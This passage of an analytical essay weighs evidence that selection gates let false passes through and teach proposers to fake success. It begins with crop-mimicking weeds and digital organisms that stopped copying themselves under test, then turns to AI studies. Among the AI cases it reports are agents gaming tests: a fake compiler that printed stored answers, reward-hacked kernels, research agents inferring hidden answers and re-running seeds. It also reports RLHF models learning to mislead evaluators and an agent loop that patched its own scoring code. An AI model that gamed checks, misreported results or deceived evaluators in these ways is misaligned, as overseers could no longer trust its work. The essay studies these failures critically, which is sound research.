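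An experiment on another weed, ryegrass, tests the causal link more directly. Weed scientist Guy Coleman wanted to know whether sprayers that identify weeds by camera would select for weeds that look like crops. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* describes his greenhouse experiment, in which an algorithm classified seedlings as wheat or ryegrass and the team bred from ryegrass selected this way. Coleman's 2024 thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, reports that two generations of selection made the ryegrass more like wheat. The heritability was 0.43, which means offspring keep a little under half of the selected parents' extra likeness to wheat. Two generations in a greenhouse do not show how far the change would go in a field. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist whom GROW interviewed, thinks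 infrared sensors could still distinguish weeds that look like the crop in ordinary light.

Selection changes whichever part of the plant farmers inspect. If they remove a weed by cleaning the harvested seed, the weed needs to match the crop only in its seeds. Common vetch normally has rounded seeds, but McElroy describes a flat-seeded form that contaminated lentil crops. When a researcher crossed the two forms, the second generation had three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one, the ratio expected if a single recessive gene causes flat seeds. A change in one gene was apparently enough for vetch to survive the cleaning.

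McElroy argues that herbicide resistance is also mimicry, because herbicides separate plants by their chemistry. On this view, farmers who switched from hand weeding to spraying changed how weeds were selected, and the weeds adapted again. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which covers 737 barnyard grasses and millets from 16 rice-growing countries, found multiple mutations that protect the plants from herbicides. Plants with these mutations can survive spraying without looking like rice. Fan has asked whether barnyard grass is now losing its resemblance to rice, but he had no answer yet.

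A weed that mimics a crop can become useful. Vavilov concluded that rye began as a weed of wheat and barley. Early farmers harvested it along with the crop and unwittingly favoured rye with larger grains that stayed on the ear, both qualities people want in a cereal. On poor soils with cold winters, rye outgrew the wheat, and farmers began to cultivate it. McElroy calls this an extreme case, since very few weeds become crops. It also depended on harvesting, which selected for useful qualities. Weeding, by contrast, favours barnyard grass with green stems, which help it escape removal but are of no use to the farmer.

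### Programs that stopped copying themselves under test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, studies digital organisms, which are short programs that evolve because they copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for room in a computer's memory. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks get to run their code faster, so they copy themselves faster. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount what happened when Ofria tried to hold copying speed constant to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations.

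Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speed in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy themselves quickly otherwise.

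None of this requires an organism to know what a test is. Suppose one mutation speeds up copying and another switches copying off in response to certain input values. An organism with only the first mutation gets deleted, while one with both survives and passes them on. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, though by other means.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main population's inputs. That helped, but speeds kept rising. The organisms now randomly performed the accelerating tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow during its test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task later.

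Repeating the test would have helped against random behaviour, since an organism that does the task half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of seeming slow in every one of ten independent tests. It would have made no difference in the first stage, when the organisms responded to the same inputs the same way every time.

The fix that finally worked tracked copying speed along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The check no longer depended on how an organism behaved in a separate environment.

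This is a first-hand anecdote, and there are no published statistics on how many runs Ofria made or how often each behaviour evolved. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32, chosen partly because they were surprising. The story is good evidence that selection can produce such behaviour, but not that it usually does.

### How accurate a disguise has to be

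*From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2013) addresses a related question with controlled experiments on when harmless prey evolve to look poisonous. The experiments used Avida, a software platform for evolving digital organisms. Half of the prey were poisonous, a quarter were safe to eat, and a quarter were potential mimics, which were also safe but could evolve an instruction that changed their appearance. Predators could evolve to attack only prey with a particular appearance. The experimenters tried eight strengths of poison, with 30 runs of each.

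When the poison was weak, predators evolved to tell the prey apart in only 3 of 26 runs. At a strength of 0.4 or more, on a scale up to 1, they did so in every run. Mimics changed their appearance in all conditions, but they clearly favoured the poisonous look only where predators had evolved to avoid it. Selection does not favour faking a cue until the gate relies on that cue.

The experimenters then made the disguise unreliable, so that predators saw it only 25% of the time and otherwise saw the mimic's true appearance. Prey still evolved to use it. With poison strengths from 0.1 to 0.4, the share of mimics that imitated poisonous prey was 17% to 29% lower than with a perfect disguise, but at the two highest strengths it was 28% and 39% higher. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that an unreliable disguise leaves enough visible mimics for some predators to specialise in hunting them, which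 increases the selection pressure on mimics to look like something else.

A poor disguise can work if mistaking the real thing for an imitation does enough harm. A predator that attacks the wrong prey loses food it had stored for reproduction, and a farmer who pulls up rice loses part of the harvest. Similarly, people who loosen a software gate for fear of losing good changes also let cruder imitations through.

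The experiment can't show whether mimics would take over, because the software fixed each class's share of births and capped each class at 1,000. Within the mimic class, though, the share that looked poisonous levelled off. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to the predators, which gain more from ignoring a disguise as it becomes more common. A software gate doesn't respond this way unless someone notices the problem and changes the gate.

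### Program repairs that pass their tests

In automated program repair, software edits a faulty program until it passes a suite of tests that people have written. GenProg does this by imitating evolution. It mutates the faulty program, and variants that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring.

Lehman and colleagues describe several odd results. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in text files. Many variants that were plainly still broken scored perfectly because one of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks to any program when the files were missing. A third project limited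 processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring or a ban on certain behaviours eventually led to working repairs in all these cases.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) systematically re-examined the patches (code changes meant to fix a fault) from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi and colleagues call a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if the patch removes the defect.

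| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered just two of the 105 defects.

Most of GenProg's patches were not even plausible, because the scoring was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and GenProg accepted 137 patches that gave wrong output. For the programming language PHP, the scoring code used the patched version of PHP to run the test script, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

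Of the 110 plausible patches, 105 were wrong, and 104 only deleted functionality. Typically, a single test used the feature, in the case where it failed, so deleting the feature made the failure go away. One such patch removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run code.

These patches may have looked good to people too. An earlier study found that developers could maintain a sample of GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of the patches are simple deletions. They add that the study does not indicate whether any of the developers thought the patches were incorrect.

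Better tests eliminated GenProg's false passes but did not lead it to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scoring, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After two more tests were added, it produced none, because it could seldom construct a correct patch. A later system, SPR, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of these were within GenProg's range. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) also notes that correct patches found by newer systems lay outside the range of all three older ones. When a system can construct so few correct changes, even a fairly strict gate keeps mostly false passes.

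Giving the system information beyond the tests helped more. Prophet, another later system, learned the typical features of successful patches from a database of human patches and used them to rank its candidates. It produced correct patches for 14 of the defects, compared with GenProg's 2.

Although GenProg is designed to evolve patches, evolution probably contributed little to the wrong ones. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the others, and a variant either passed the last one or scored no better. Without partial successes to build on, the search easily becomes random. RSRepair does search at random, and 40 of its 44 plausible patches were wrong. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3 of those, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

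GenProg's record is therefore strong evidence for claim (a), that false passes get through, but weak evidence for claim (c), that the proposer adapts to produce them. Deletions were easy to make without such adaptation, and they passed the tests.

### Conditions for adaptation, and how AI loops differ

The barnyard grass and Ofria's organisms, by contrast, did adapt. Their variants differed in heritable ways. Each gate relied on a cue, such as a seedling's appearance or speed in a separate test, that could change without the target changing. Selection also continued for a long time, across hundreds of generations for the weeds.

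A software loop usually has far fewer rounds. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments, each starting from a single surviving version. Under those conditions, blind mutation would have little chance of finding an elaborate change that only looks good, but an agent can read a failure report and write a change to suit the check in one step, as Codex did when it memorised verse numbers. Unlike mutation, an agent can also read a description of what people want and try to provide it.

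An agent can also learn from its failures, whereas a weed that the farmer pulls up before it sets seed contributes nothing to the next generation. An agent that reads the log of its rejected attempts can work out what the gate accepts, so it can learn a good deal even when the loop keeps very few changes.

But inheritance may be weaker in software loops. The barnyard grass plants that a farmer inspects also produce the next seedlings, so when the farmer spares plants that look like rice, their seedlings will look like rice too. In autoresearch, the language model that proposes the edits stays the same whichever edits survive. The surviving code and the log can influence its later edits, but only while it can read them. The weeds are a closer parallel to loops in which an agent rewrites its own harness, or in which the gate's approvals are used to train the model.

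## Experiments that compare the visible score with a hidden one

Researchers can check how good a loop's accepted changes are by scoring each version with a hidden measure that doesn't influence the loop and comparing the result with the visible score the gate used.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of AI agents that operate computers, includes a small, clean example. Its developers wanted to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and let it repeatedly revise its method for choosing the tasks and calculating the prediction. After each revision, the agent saw only the average error from fitting the method to five of the models and predicting the sixth. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose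 from 3.90 to 4.00.

The search did no real harm, but almost none of its apparent progress carried over to the withheld model. Only one model was withheld, so the result might have been different with another. Larger experiments in 2026 made the same comparison for programming and AI research.

### Tests of single features and of combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write whole programs from written specifications. The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

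Each task has a set of visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, and a set of hidden tests. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification warns that users will combine features, and the reference solutions pass both sets.

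The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, an open-source coding tool that they ran with models from several other companies. Most of the resulting programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely, so the visible scores were almost no help in choosing between them. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure.

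The gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 means the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues point out that some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, while some long ones divide neatly into parts. The trend is also across different tasks, not across rounds of one loop, so it is not evidence for claim (b), that the share of false passes grows over the rounds.

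### Keeping the best version so far

If selection on the visible score causes the gap between visible and hidden scores, a procedure that selects more strongly should produce a larger gap. *SpecBench* compares three procedures. *Linear* edits one program repeatedly and returns the last version. *Autoresearch*, named after Karpathy's loop, also edits one program repeatedly but keeps the version with the best visible score. *AIDE* builds a tree of versions and extends the most promising one.

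The results differed by agent. Claude Code's gap was about the same under all three. Codex had its largest gap when the loop kept the best version so far, and its highest hidden score under AIDE. OpenCode had its largest gap under AIDE and did better under the other two.

The typical gap widened with more search steps under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. Linear never rolls anything back, so selection by a gate cannot explain its widening gap. More likely, the agent responded to each failed test with a fix for only the feature it tested. A proposer that can see test results may gradually fit its changes to the tests even if no gate selects among those changes.

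In one run, though, selection clearly made the outcome worse. The task was to write a C compiler. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it for its higher visible score, even though it could not compile anything.

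### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call the whole of Δ a "reward hacking gap", but a program can have a large gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, each visible test uses one feature, and each hidden test uses five that fail independently. The program then passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points from ordinary mistakes. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so ordinary mistakes could also explain some of the gap's growth with program size. A program that passes no tests, however, has a gap of zero.

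The researchers inspected and classified the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately, and the features failed to share information. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores than stronger models did, although their visible scores were nearly the same. This suggests that the gaps come more from inability than from gaming, since a stronger model should be at least as good at finding exploits.

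A further experiment added combinations of features to the visible tests. If an agent can write a properly connected program but has no reason to, these tests should close the gap between the visible and hidden scores. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The missing incentive seems to explain much of the database gap, while on some other tasks the agents probably could not write a properly connected program.

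A gap between visible and hidden scores can also arise because the developers' tests leave out a kind of input. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. This gap of 14.5 points is smaller than the median of 55 for the autonomous AIDE runs, though the compiler was also a much larger project. Nearly all its hidden failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so the developers had no test that would have exposed the problem.

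The cause of a false pass hardly matters for claim (a), that false passes get through, because any program that passes the gate without doing its job counts as one. It matters a great deal for claim (c), that the proposer learns from the gate to produce false passes. An agent that can't connect the parts of a database would fail in the same way even if it had never seen a verdict, so its failure isn't evidence that it learned from the gate.

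### From 10 steps to 100

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same four researchers, tracked both scores over the course of a search. Its agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speedup when it ran alone, and the hidden score was the speedup in training a whole AI model with the new kernel.

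A task counted as hacked if the visible speedup was above 1.0 and the hidden one was 1.0 or less, or if the hidden test failed. By this definition, hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The definition covers some kernels that exploit the test, such as those that work only for the input sizes it uses. But it can also cover real improvements that are too small to notice. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

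The rise doesn't establish claim (b) either. The percentage is a share of all tasks, and a task can count as hacked only once it has some visible gain, which becomes more likely as the search goes on. Suppose 35% of tasks had a visible gain after 10 steps and 77% after 100, and three quarters of those gains were false at both points. The hacking rate would rise from 26% to 58%, although the share of visible gains that were false stayed the same. Testing claim (b) requires knowing what share of visible gains are false at each step.

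The exact percentages are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues, who reprint the study as an appendix to *SpecBench*, describe them both as the share of hacked tasks and as the difference between visible and hidden success rates. These measures are equal only if no task improves on the hidden score alone. They also report a 78.5% hacking rate for ordinary 100-step kernel runs, well above the 57.8%. The upward trend is therefore more informative than either endpoint.

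They suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate gains, after which the search increasingly selects exploits. This would be claim (b) but not claim (c), since running out of good ideas would be enough to produce the trend.

The researchers also had the agent review its search history for signs of hacking, and added any warnings to later prompts. When each new best score triggered a review, hacking on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. With the same reviews, hacking rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm-design problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark based on programming contests. When reviews instead happened at random, with a 10%, 15% or 20% chance after each step, the rates on the kernel tasks were 81.6%, 61.5% and 79.9%. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work so much better than 10% or 20%, so some of these differences may be noise.

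### Researchers that could check their score without limit

The automated research agent from Anthropic that got round a cap on submissions by rationing them belonged to a larger experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's answers. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

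PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model),

where each term is a model's accuracy. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

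The agents never saw the test answers, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to guide development rather than to measure the final result. In one extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Part of each winner's lead was probably luck. The method also depended on that particular chain of winners, which another researcher could not reproduce just by following the same steps.

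Other agents found patterns in the data that revealed answers without the weak model's help, inferred some hidden answers from the server's responses, or obtained answers by running code. The researchers predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

There is still evidence that the 0.97 was more than an artefact. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, then tested the two best methods on new kinds of data, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where it relied on an ability that the strong model largely lacked.

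Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods at a larger scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's own judgements was too crude, and they tested only one method. The loop had evidently found useful methods for the small models, but its score was a poor guide to their value elsewhere.

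### A broader visible score

A follow-up from the same programme used a gate that was harder to pass by narrow means. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes).

The visible score for each fault combined three to five benchmarks as a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. Another AI model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts before training, and a hidden benchmark measured the results. For all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

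By contrast, a search with only one visible benchmark produced gains that mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the text it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on the visible benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, that distance grew by 11.9% and shrank by 2.0%. Chen and colleagues then ran three more teams on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each team optimised for a different benchmark and improved on it, but on the measures that a team had not optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

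Even the broader gate could miss a loss that was obvious across many methods, because it checked each method separately. To protect the models' general abilities, it rejected a method only if the trained model's margin of error on an ability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. On a test of following precise instructions, all ten winning methods scored lower than the untrained models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be noise, so the gate let it through. But if the drops had been independent noise, all ten scores would have fallen only about one time in a thousand.

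Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating afterwards and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a luckier score. This was the only kind of cheating that ever succeeded, and one re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The researchers tested four methods from different points on the leaderboard for each of two faults, to see what continued selection achieves. They used open-ended conversations, scored from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, a method at the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Moving from the middle to the top of the leaderboard therefore improved the visible score much more than the behaviour. With so few methods, though, the researchers could not tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

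### Keeping rewrites by a hidden grade

In most of these experiments, the proposer tried to improve the same score that the gate used. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that separates the proposer's score from the gate's. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, developed AIDE² and also produced *SpecBench* and the kernel study.

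AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task, such as training a model or solving a scheduling problem, and gets a visible score after each attempt. It returns one solution when its fixed budget runs out. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-rewriting coding agent, AIDE² changes the harness but not the language model inside it.

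The outer loop grades a version a of the research agent by

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x̂ₜ),

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution that the agent returns for task t, and r is that solution's score on data the agent never saw. The loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The grade is hidden only from the agent under revision. The agent that proposes the rewrites can read the grades of all earlier versions.

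In an eight-day run, the outer loop kept 7 of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Because the outer loop had selected on this grade, some of the rise could have been luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. They also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task the outer loop had not used.

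| | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests, rating) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
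| Reward hacking on kernels (lower is better) | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks and matched or beat the human-built agent. Most of the improvement came by step 47. The outer loop kept two more rewrites after that, but they clearly improved performance only on ALE-Bench.

The fall in reward hacking is more surprising, since the grade did not measure it. The researchers tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. They counted a combination as hacked if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. The earlier kernel study used a different definition and longer searches, so its percentages are not comparable with these.

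### Why hiding the grade could matter

Suppose one rewrite makes the research agent better at fitting the visible examples, while another makes it write solutions that also work on new data. The first may get a higher visible score even though the second gets a higher hidden grade. Even a small difference like this can add up over many rewrites.

The rejected rewrites suggest that this difference is common. Across three runs of AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so a gate using that score would have kept them. Some of them may not have been bad, because the grade is noisy too. Some rejected rewrites fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is less than the normal variation between runs.

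The breeders' theory of correlated traits may explain the fall in hacking. If the habits that help an agent do well on unseen data also make it less likely to exploit a test, selecting agents that do well on unseen data will also reduce hacking. In one possible example, the final agent's code adds an instruction to every request for code, saying that unseen data will determine the score and that robust solutions are preferable. The code also has a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed that rule on past runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They did not establish which rewrites reduced the hacking.

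Hiding the scoring may also help because agents can't choose how their solutions are scored. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes agents that compete in machine-learning contests. A separate program scores every solution on the same hidden data, and the agents see the score but not the answers. Their average percentile rank rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents instead calculated their own scores, using whatever division of the data they chose, their average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours.

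*AIRA_2* concludes that the main problem was inconsistent scoring, although the pattern looks like overfitting. Choosing the final solution with fresh data made little difference compared with using the data that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted the search data, fresh data should have picked out noticeably better solutions. With inconsistent scoring, a lucky division of the data could make a poor solution look good and send the search in the wrong direction. Bugs in the agents' own scoring code had also produced perfect scores. On this account, the benefit comes from giving every solution the same independent test, whether or not the proposer can see the result.

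AIDE² does not settle the question, because Srikanth and colleagues report no comparison run in which the outer loop kept rewrites based on the visible score. The fall in hacking could therefore be due to the hidden grade, to better agents in general, or to chance.

The sample is also small. The fall from 55% to 32% is from 21 to 12 of 38 combinations, and some of these probably share a kernel, which would make them less independent than 38 separate tests. The rate would also fall if an agent sped up fewer kernels on the visible test. Two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites, but the benchmark results and hacking rates come from agents produced by the first run.

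Hiding a grade also doesn't prevent a loop from changing how it is computed. The scoring program for one task had been crashing on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The researchers describe the patch as a repair, and it seems to be one. But it may have raised the agent's grade without improving its research, and it means the outer loop could change how its own gate worked.

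No person approved the rewrites, and they would have been difficult to review. Srikanth and colleagues found the resulting agents complex and hard to interpret, and could not tell which parts of the code improved performance and which were unused leftovers from earlier rewrites.

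## Experiments on what approval teaches the proposer

In many loops, though not in AIDE², a person decides which changes to keep and can judge them only by how good they seem in the time available. If a proposer learns from such approvals, as claim (c) holds, its wrong answers should become more convincing.

### Training on what evaluators approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran what they call the first systematic study of this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the reward model.

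The study used two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. The researchers could check both models' work independently, because readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

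The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a third. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

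Next, 35 experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
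|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns give the evaluators' false positive rate, which corresponds to f, the chance that a gate keeps a change that does not improve the target. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate from problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of problems cannot explain the rise. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

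The original and trained question-answering models both invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly, for example by making up statistics. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full tests, and its structure was clear enough for the evaluator to find the fault by reading the code. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 33%. Its evaluator struggled to follow the code and instead wrote three tests, all of which the program passed.

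As a control, the researchers trained the models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method, made wrong answers persuasive.

### A replication with the stories restored

The question-answering result has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could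 not have identified correct answers if it had, so training could improve little except how persuasive the answers were.

With the original set-up and the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that can read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference.

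According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, since people often approve work without reading everything behind it, but a weaker reason to hide most of the story from the model that has to answer the question.

The replication covers one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. It shows that this kind of reward can teach a model to answer correctly when that is possible. It does not show whether the 28% of answers that were wrong became more convincing, as claim (c) predicts.

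A model could become both more accurate and more persuasive. Suppose that evaluators approve 80% of correct answers throughout, and that training raises their approval of wrong ones from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. If accuracy also rises from 49% to 72%, the share of false passes among approved answers falls from 38% to 25%. Without the gain in persuasiveness, it would have fallen to 19%. Claim (c) would then be true of this model even though the share of false passes shrinks, contrary to claim (b).

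These objections apply less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this experiment. The reward came from two easy tests rather than from people, which is a more basic limitation. A model that has learned to pass easy tests will tend to pass an evaluator's easy tests too.

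### Simulated customers and voters

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) describes a training procedure close to a revert-and-approve loop. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 products, and an AI model playing 20 different customers chose between them. Training used the pitch that the majority preferred and discarded the other. A second version also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, using small Qwen and Llama models. The audience judged the messages without seeing the product descriptions or articles behind them.

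Approval rose in most cases. After Llama was trained on comments as well as choices, its pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9% of simulated comparisons. Real people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The evidence that the pitches became more deceptive is much weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points.

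Deceptive pitches were also rare. An AI judge found misrepresentation in 2.28% of Llama's pitches before training and 2.60% after training with comments, or about 23 and 27 of 1,024. When the judge assessed the untrained model's pitches three times, its figure ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase is smaller than the variation between passes. So few false claims could hardly account for a six-point gain in approval. The human comparison confirms that people liked the trained model's pitches, but it is no evidence that they liked them because of false claims.

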